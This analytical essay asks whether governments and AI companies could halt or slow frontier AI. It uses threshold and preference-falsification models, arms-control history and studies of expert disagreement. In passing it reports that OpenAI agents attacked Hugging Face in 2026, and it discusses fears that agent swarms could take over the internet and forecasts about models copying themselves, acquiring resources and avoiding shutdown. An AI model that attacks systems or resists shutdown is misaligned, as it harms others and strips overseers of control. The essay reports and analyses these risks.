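*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices between two options where people care how many others choose each one. Joining a strike is an example, because it is much riskier to be one of five strikers than one of five thousand. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

If 100 people in a square had thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 would break a window. The person with a threshold of 1 would then join, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 were rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 were replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person would still break the window, but the riot would end there because nobody else would be willing to join a single rioter.

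The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter points out that a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Similarly, the fact that no AI company has stopped is poor evidence about how many would like to.

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *r* of the crowd is acting now, the share acting at the next step is *F*(*r*), and the movement stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are, is 12.2, only five or six people end up rioting. If it is 12.3, a difference no opinion poll could detect, practically everyone does.

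Real crowds are probably less finely balanced. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the group. In the second crowd, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might join the lone rioter on a whim, and the chain would start again.

Suppose that five companies lead in AI and that each would stop if the other four did. Each has a threshold of four, so none will stop first and all five continue, although they would all prefer to stop. A riot needs someone willing to go first, but the companies don't need one of them to do so, because a government could order all five to stop on the same day. Countries have no government above them, so they would need a treaty to stop together.

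### Hidden preferences

One reason thresholds are hard to observe, according to the economist Kuran (1989) in *Sparks and prairie fires*, is that people who dislike their government often hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. In his model, people deciding what to say in public weigh their reputation against their integrity. Supporting a side is better for their reputation when that side has more supporters, but they lose some integrity if they say something they don't believe.

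In a simplified version, each person's private opinion has a score from 0, for complete support of the government, to 1, for complete support of the opposition. If reputation and integrity matter equally, people speak up for the opposition only when their score plus the share of the public they expect to support it is more than 1. If everyone scores 0.8 and expects the opposition to have 10% support, they all stay quiet, and the government seems to have no opponents. If some minor event then leads them to expect 21%, they all speak up for the opposition.

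Kuran's examples include the revolutions in Iran and Russia. In September 1977 the CIA described Iran as an island of stability, and 16 months later the Shah fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. In December 1978 his aides expected his exile to last beyond April, when his permission to stay in France would run out, and were trying to find him a new host country. Speaking in Switzerland early in 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, Lenin said he expected his own generation to die before the revolution came.

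Kuran's article came out a few months before the revolutions in Eastern Europe. In January 1989 Erich Honecker, the leader of East Germany, said the Berlin Wall might stand for another 50 or 100 years. About 70,000 people marched against his government in Leipzig on 9 October, and about 300,000 marched two weeks later. The Wall opened on 9 November. Kuran later explained these revolutions in the same way, arguing that East Europeans had hidden how much they disliked their governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

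He also explains why revolutions seem inevitable afterwards. Once people feel safe enough to describe their grievances, historians have many causes to choose from. Whether or not governments halt AI, writers will probably look back and find clear signs from 2026 that the outcome was inevitable.

This model fits AI only in part. People in democracies can criticise AI companies without much risk, so there may be little hidden opposition among the public. People are more likely to hide their views if they are employees of AI companies, officials whose governments want to race, or living in China. One member of the European Parliament agreed with PauseAI's leaders but asked them for more public support, which is a small example of a politician waiting for others to move. But several heads of AI companies already say openly that the danger is serious and keep going because their rivals do, so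 their behaviour reflects thresholds rather than secrecy.

### Nixon and biological weapons

The United States spent 25 years developing biological weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the programme had just reached fruition when President Nixon ended it. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all biological weapons that kill or incapacitate, and added toxins to the ban the following February. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile, though it continued research on defences.

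Nixon acted without waiting for the Soviet Union and without a treaty obliging him to. His decision counts against the claims that governments never give up a weapon they have learned to make and that a well-funded programme with momentum always survives.

The United States gave up little, however. It kept its nuclear weapons, which were more powerful and predictable, and it had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, secretly expanded its own programme. An American president could order AI companies to stop just as abruptly, but he would have to believe either that the country could do without superintelligence or that building it was more dangerous than letting China try.

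### The path to the 1987 missile treaty

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer parallel, because two rivals gave up weapons that both valued. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach most Western European capitals. NATO decided in December 1979 to seek limits on such missiles while preparing to deploy 572 American ones in Europe. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. Most analysts considered this "zero option" a non-starter, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012).

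For several years the analysts seemed to be right. In 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, proposed a compromise to his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods: each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The proposal met opposition in Washington and got no support in Moscow. In November 1983, as the first American Pershing II missiles reached West Germany, the Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

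Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. That October he dropped the demand that British and French weapons be counted with American ones. At a summit in Reykjavik a year later, he offered to remove all such missiles from Europe, but he tied the offer to limits on American missile defence, and the talks stalled again.

Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how little even insiders could predict. In early February 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, told American visitors he doubted there would be any progress in Reagan's last two years. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued in a memorandum for negotiating over the missiles separately from the other issues. He wrote that scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major new initiative would persuade Washington to negotiate seriously.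 The Soviet leadership agreed the next day. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, within three years of its taking effect. Moscow also accepted intrusive inspections, which surprised the Americans who had proposed them.

This is strong evidence that a dead negotiation can revive quickly. But the last ten months depended on years of earlier work. American negotiators had presented a draft treaty in February 1982, and both sides had teams that knew the subject thoroughly. Both countries also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, which made it safer to give up the weapons covered by the treaty. A country that gave up superintelligence would have no such protection if its rival secretly built it.

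People who favour racing can also cite the treaty. Bohlen and colleagues think the Soviet Union gave way partly because NATO had deployed its missiles, so that an arms build-up helped to produce disarmament. This argument applies poorly to AI if the main danger is losing control. Missiles could sit unused in West Germany for years as a bargaining chip, but a developer that built a superintelligence for leverage might cause the disaster that the talks were meant to prevent.

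The effect of public pressure is harder to judge. Bohlen and colleagues think the huge anti-nuclear protests of the early 1980s had little influence on the talks. The US State Department's history, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), 1987*, describes European public opinion as decisive in getting NATO governments to accept the zero option. Both may be right. The protesters failed to keep the missiles out, but European leaders who had lived through the protests did not want to explain to voters why they had turned down a treaty.

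### What changed between January and August 2026

AI politics in 2026 is a useful test because several people who had dismissed the idea of a slowdown came to support one. The table distinguishes changes in what people said, voluntary changes in what companies or governments did, and limits that bind people who would rather not slow down.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Amodei calls stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable | Nothing (the starting point) |
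| 4 June | Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause | Words |
| July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI later pauses some development | Voluntary practice |
| 6–8 September | Jakub Pachocki and Jacob Coxon warn against racing | Words |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and commits Anthropic to outside evaluators | Words and voluntary practice |
| September | The White House takes steps towards an incident hotline with China | Government practice |
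| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Words, and perhaps voluntary practice |
| By 2 October | Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety | Words, against cooperation |
| 3 November | Voters reject data centres in local ballots | Binding limits, but on buildings |
| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call | Words, and perhaps voluntary practice |
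| November | Amodei proposes binding limits but still rejects a pause | Words and voluntary practice |

In January, both Musk and Amodei treated a slowdown as hopeless. Kahn recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but a general slowdown was not one of the remedies.

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI systems might soon design their own successors. The company thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a pause only if several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms.

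In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic had announced a high threshold. It had not committed itself to anything, but it had told rivals and governments what it would take for the company to stop. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before the announcement.

Some critics thought nothing had changed. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) described the statement as the 2023 pause campaign with "apparently more rational" arguments. It pointed out that humans were still around three years later and American unemployment was only 4.3%. These facts are a fair reply to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but they have little bearing on systems that nobody has built yet.

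*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. This was the first time that year that a leading company had given up some progress because it changed its mind. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and presented it as a generational leap.

### The September turn

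On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He said it was absurd to race ahead at all costs. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger thought his company was trying its best, but he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

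The timing of these statements fits one of Kuran's cascades, in which each statement makes the next one safer, but nobody has shown that Hubinger or Pachocki had been hiding these views. OpenAI's chief scientist was asking for restraint while the company's models were improving faster than ever. Over the same few days, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

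On 12 September Amodei reversed part of his January position. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

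He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. He wrote that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and he compared studying them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He therefore had specific reasons for changing his view, and one of them was an event that had not yet happened in January.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two depend on rivals and governments, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons. He also said that pacing did not mean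 halting training.

Other company heads moved in the same direction. Musk replied that Amodei was "right", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, and Altman said that rules and standards were "not at a place" to keep advancing AI. Two months earlier, Altman had been predicting that superintelligence would be hugely positive. Russell had already reported in July that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would stop if everyone else did. By mid-September, the heads of four leading American developers had all expressed some support for slowing down or stopping, though mostly if others did too.

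The two governments that could have met that condition reacted badly. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China and blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering.

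China's reply is weaker evidence that it would refuse to stop together with the United States than it sounds. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and his plan kept the export controls on chips. Guo was rejecting an American company's proposal, which described his country as the threat. Neither he nor Bessent was answering an offer to stop together, because no government had made one.

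John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that he had suspected the calls for a slowdown were a performance, then decided it hardly mattered whether they were. He thought that as long as both powers had such strong reasons to continue, a slowdown could work only if each believed the other would slow down too. Cooperation in a stag hunt depends on the same mutual belief, and in September neither government was trying to create it.

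### The accord, the hotline and the rejection

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page text calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning it was not legally binding. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

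The signatories and the White House interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Seventeen days after Amodei proposed outside evaluators, the president and five other companies had endorsed a version of the idea. But evaluators can only report what they find, and Basu summarises the message to the industry as an instruction to press ahead and police itself.

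The companies' behaviour that day was just as mixed. Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors.

The two governments also took a first small step toward cooperation in September. During a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced moves to set up a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents. Amodei later applauded it. The hotline would let each side tell the other about an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, though it would not limit AI itself. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban treaty. Both agreements followed the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, so the hotline may have been more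 a sign of better relations than a cause of the treaty.

Nothing similar followed in 2026. By 2 October Trump had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, despite the progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Someone who had seen only the hotline announcement might have thought cooperation was under way, and would have had to revise that view within days.

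### November

The year's only binding limits affecting AI development came from local voters. On 3 November Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution. Campaigners for a pause can take the results as evidence that the public will restrict a rich industry when it gets the chance. Sceptics can reply that these voters were objecting to a building near their homes, not to superintelligence. The measures also leave existing chips running and let companies build elsewhere.

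On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call added some governments to the voluntary approach, but the United States and China, the two countries that could halt most frontier training, did not sign.

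Later that month Amodei went further than he had in September and proposed legislation. His outline included "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic began applying weaker versions of some of his principles to itself, and by then outside evaluators had started work at the company. The estimated effect of Anthropic's waiting period is small, a few weeks at most, but the company accepted it without any guarantee that rivals would do the same.

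Over ten months he had changed his mind about slowing AI development, but he still called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He repeated his January reason, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and added that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

His view in November is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's in June, because if a pause is infeasible, the world doesn't have the option the company wanted it to have. The two statements are consistent if he meant that a pause is infeasible now and that governments should make it possible in case they need it later. That position is close to Carlsmith's argument for building brakes.

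### Two readings of the year

Those who think a halt is possible can point to how wrong confident people have been. In January Amodei considered a substantial slowdown untenable, but by November he was drafting a law to bring one about. If a well-informed insider can change his mind that much in ten months, his remaining claim that a pause is infeasible deserves less trust than his position suggests. His change of mind also followed an incident in which nobody was hurt, so a worse one might persuade governments too.

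People who call the race unstoppable can accept all of this and still reply that the race continued. No country adopted a binding limit on frontier training, models improved faster than before, and the most powerful government involved responded with a page of voluntary promises. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to achieve the opposite.

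This second reading describes the year's results better, but it doesn't show that the race can't be stopped. Most of the people who changed their minds build AI, and they say they can't stop alone. The people with the power to make them stop, above all in Washington and Beijing, had hardly changed their positions. The same pattern would be expected whether a halt was a year or two away or was never going to happen.

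A rough calculation shows why a change in rhetoric should raise estimates of a slowdown only a little. Suppose that in January someone put the chance of a binding slowdown at 10%. Suppose also that company leaders would call for a slowdown beforehand in 90% of cases where governments went on to impose one, and in 50% of cases where they did not. After hearing those calls, that person should raise the estimate to about 17%. A signed agreement with inspections would justify a much larger increase, because governments that don't intend to slow down seldom sign one.

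### Reversals that never came

People remember the missile treaty because it was signed, but the same documents record several proposals that failed. Gorbachev wanted to sign a treaty halving long-range nuclear weapons in 1988, before Reagan left office, but the two countries did not sign a treaty reducing them until 1991. The Soviet Union had offered in June 1986 to cut conventional forces in Europe by a quarter, and Akhromeyev complained the following February that nobody had replied. The National Security Archive sees the period as one of missed opportunities. Most proposals that experts called non-starters probably failed.

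Kuran's theory explains why political surprises happen, but it doesn't predict which ones will. A government with no visible opponents may be close to collapse, or it may be popular. The theory gives a good reason not to be certain that the politics of AI will stay as they are, but it doesn't justify putting the chance of a halt at 50% rather than 5%.

Politics can also turn suddenly towards racing. The missile treaty followed one such turn. In 1977 the United States saw no particular threat in the SS-20 and had no comparable missile in development. Then Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in a speech that the Soviet advantage was growing, and two years later NATO decided to deploy 572 new warheads. The treaty that reversed this decision ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew.

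A halt on AI could collapse through the same threshold effect that might produce it, in which each developer acts once enough others have. Suppose six developers have stopped and each will resume as soon as one other does. If one resumes, the other five will follow, even if none of the six has changed its opinion of the danger. An AI attack could also restart the race if a government blamed a rival's system and decided it needed a stronger one of its own.

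Speed also matters. The Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, and the treaty came four years later. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right and AI is doing all AI research by the end of 2028, a process that slow would finish after the period when it could help most. Governments could carry out a halt much faster than they destroyed the missiles, since they would only need to order a few companies to stop training. Agreeing on inspections would be the slow part, but draft agreements such as MIRI's could shorten it if leaders changed their minds.

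## Studies and surveys of why observers disagree

By December 2026, people who had followed the same incidents, essays and summits still disagreed about whether anyone could slow AI in time. Most research on why people disagree about AI concerns how dangerous it is, not whether anyone can stop it. But governments are unlikely to accept the drawbacks of a halt unless enough people agree about the danger, so it matters whether argument or evidence can reduce the disagreement.

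### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough attempt to find out why observers disagree took place in April and May 2023. It followed a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting events, usually political ones a year or two ahead. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. Critics suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for worrying.

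*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up and later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. They also recruited 11 people, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. They found this concerned group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

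The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. At each meeting, both had to summarise the other's view. The median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was initially 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left most people alive would not count.

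Even this small change owed little to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave a political reason, that governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or a stop now looked more likely.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about itself. A reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed one exception. The sceptics left out the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

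### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions that would have an answer by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants then estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and what the risk would be if it was.

The question that narrowed the gap most was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could, outside the laboratory, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

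Rosenberg and colleagues use the names Blake and Yael for the pair of opponents whose expected change was the median for this question. Blake, the sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, the concerned participant, put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Their pooled forecasts put the chance that METR would find them at 22%, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point, or 5%. The best crux would thus reduce disagreement mainly by reassuring worried people if nothing alarming happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 met part of the description, but OpenAI could still shut them down.

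Some of this stubbornness follows from arithmetic. A consistent person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. Several answers together might narrow the gap more. Ten unrelated questions of the same strength would close about 40% of it, but the answers are probably related, and nobody asked the participants about combinations.

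For both groups, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while most sceptics wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics cared more about whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%. If a pause depended on expert judgement, a panel drawn from one camp would probably fail to persuade the other.

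Some popular topics mattered very little. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which also included the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The figures in the table don't add up because they are median forecasts.

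| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Both groups also thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work (the concerned group gave this an 88% chance and the sceptics 90%). But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

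So the dispute is largely about time. If the sceptics are right, people have centuries to learn how to control AI, and it is much too early to say that dangerous AI can't be stopped. The sceptics also put more trust in restraint after powerful AI is built. They gave a 20% chance that by 2100 it will exist but not be widely used, whether because of an agreement, cost or some other reason, while the concerned group gave a 4% chance.

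In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. When the institute reviewed the tournament's early forecasts that year, it found that both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI tests, superforecasters more than experts. This is evidence against the sceptics' sense of timing, but it has less bearing on their other main arguments, that killing everyone is very hard and that people would react to early signs of danger. The institute has left open how much people who are right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

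The sceptics took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. People whose estimates of the danger differ two-hundredfold can evidently support the same precautions.

The experiment shows that careful people can know the arguments and still disagree. It had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how people in general would respond.

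### Unfamiliar ideas, causes and history

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gives more weight to ignorance as a cause of disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, and 111 replied, about two-thirds of them academics. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and wanted AGI sooner. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation.

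Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. For example, 63% had never heard of, or had only heard of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

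Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing this research than from rejecting it. But the link is weak: knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also had participants read a short passage about AI, in most cases a warning, and their opinions barely changed. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment changed their opinions just as little after reading far more.

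The two clusters also overlap. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The response rate was about 10%, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but holding both views is reasonable and close to what the sceptical forecasters said.

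If knowledge isn't the main difference, values might be. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and since revised, tested this using 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show popular with technologists. The study used language models to break each guest's arguments about AI into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. It then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for premises that could not both be true.

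On existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the basic disagreements and forecasts made up 26%, well above the 29% and 11% that the mix of premises would predict. Current facts accounted for 19%, about half the expected share, and values for 11%. In a typical comparison, LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

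Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this tested only the summaries, not the later sorting. Podcast guests may also leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer unstated premises to allow for this, which helps only if the models infer them accurately. Values probably matter more to the question of stopping AI. Amodei calls a pause "undesirable" as well as infeasible, and someone who expects AI to cure most diseases would expect to lose more by waiting than someone who doesn't.

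In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the dispute to different views of history. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, from sceptics, who doubt it will. They argue that the two groups disagree about questions science can't settle, such as whether technology as a whole grows exponentially and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict.

Their examples of bad extrapolation come from both camps. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams calculated from the growth of coal output that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Theodore Modis, a leading critic of such curves, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

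Fisher and Severini go too far in treating these questions as beyond evidence. They wrote in January 2025, when it was still reasonable to doubt that AI would soon help much with research. AI now does a growing and measurable share of AI research. But their argument holds up better against the inevitability claim, because a record of fast progress can't show that progress will continue whatever people decide. They also think that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. PauseAI makes the same complaint about the belief that a pause is impossible, but Fisher and Severini also blame predictions of transformation, including warnings, since a rival may take a warning about superintelligence as a reason to build it first.

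### Where people disagree about stopping AI

None of this research asked people why they think a halt is possible or impossible. An exchange between Amodei and Lifland comes closer. Amodei published his second essay on pacing on 30 November 2026, and Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who have the same access as employees. Both want governments to be able to block dangerous training runs. They disagree about a pause, which Amodei rejects and Lifland wants as soon as possible.

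Most of this difference comes from how much delay they think safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, and the United States might gain that much by itself. Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work, so he thinks China's cooperation is probably necessary. Two people could therefore agree about Chinese politics and still disagree about a treaty, because only one of them thinks it necessary.

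Lifland complains that Amodei hardly mentions international coordination. That is slightly unfair, because Amodei repeats his earlier proposal to seek coordination with China on safety. But he pairs it with export controls on chips, and his main plan doesn't depend on China agreeing.

Other critics of the essay also disagree with Amodei mainly about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's argument that slowing down need not let China win, because America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. But he doubts that good practice at the leading companies can make superintelligence safe, and he calls the standard that Anthropic wants its rivals to copy "woefully inadequate".

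Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Slowing to 50 would cut the braking distance by more than two-thirds, but that helps only if the driver can see the edge in time. The choice between pacing and stopping AI development therefore depends partly on whether there will be clear warning before AI becomes uncontrollable.

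**Whether China would agree.** Amodei would pursue cooperation from a position of strength, whereas Lifland would pause first and then negotiate. Lifland's plan would find out what China would do instead of assuming it. But six months of talks during a full American pause would use up the whole lead that MIRI estimates, and American officials would have to tell a real refusal from hard bargaining. Amodei's approach protects the lead but gives China more reason to think that any agreement is meant to keep it behind.

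Observers disagree about whether inspectors could catch cheating, and for how long. Amodei doubted in January that anyone could enforce a stop, while Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce one for at least a few years. A secret project with 1% of the leader's compute might need from 2.6 to 26 years to catch up, depending largely on how much a halt slowed research on algorithms. The lower figure would be long enough if alignment took two years, but not if it took ten. So people who agree on today's chip counts can still disagree about a treaty if they expect research to slow by different amounts.

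**Whether a disaster would bring action in time.** The 2023 experiment included a question about two AI disasters before 2030, the second deadlier than the first. In a version that took about ten minutes, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of existential catastrophe to 37% after such disasters. In a fuller version that took about an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's initial 25%. The wording may account for some of the difference, but the answers show how people can treat the same disaster as evidence that AI is deadly or as the event that finally makes governments act. The attack on Hugging Face drew a stronger response from company heads than from governments.

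Multiplying probabilities can show which of these disagreements matters most between two particular people. In an invented example, a hopeful observer gives China a 60% chance of agreeing to a halt, inspections an 80% chance of working if it does, and chip limits a 70% chance of then holding for long enough. Together, these give a halt a 34% chance of succeeding. A doubtful observer who gives 10%, 50% and 50% gets 2.5%. Adopting the hopeful observer's figures for both technical questions would raise the doubter's estimate only to 5.6%, while adopting the figure for China alone would raise it to 15%. More work on inspections therefore might not persuade someone whose main doubt is political.

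Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would put less weight on all these questions. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

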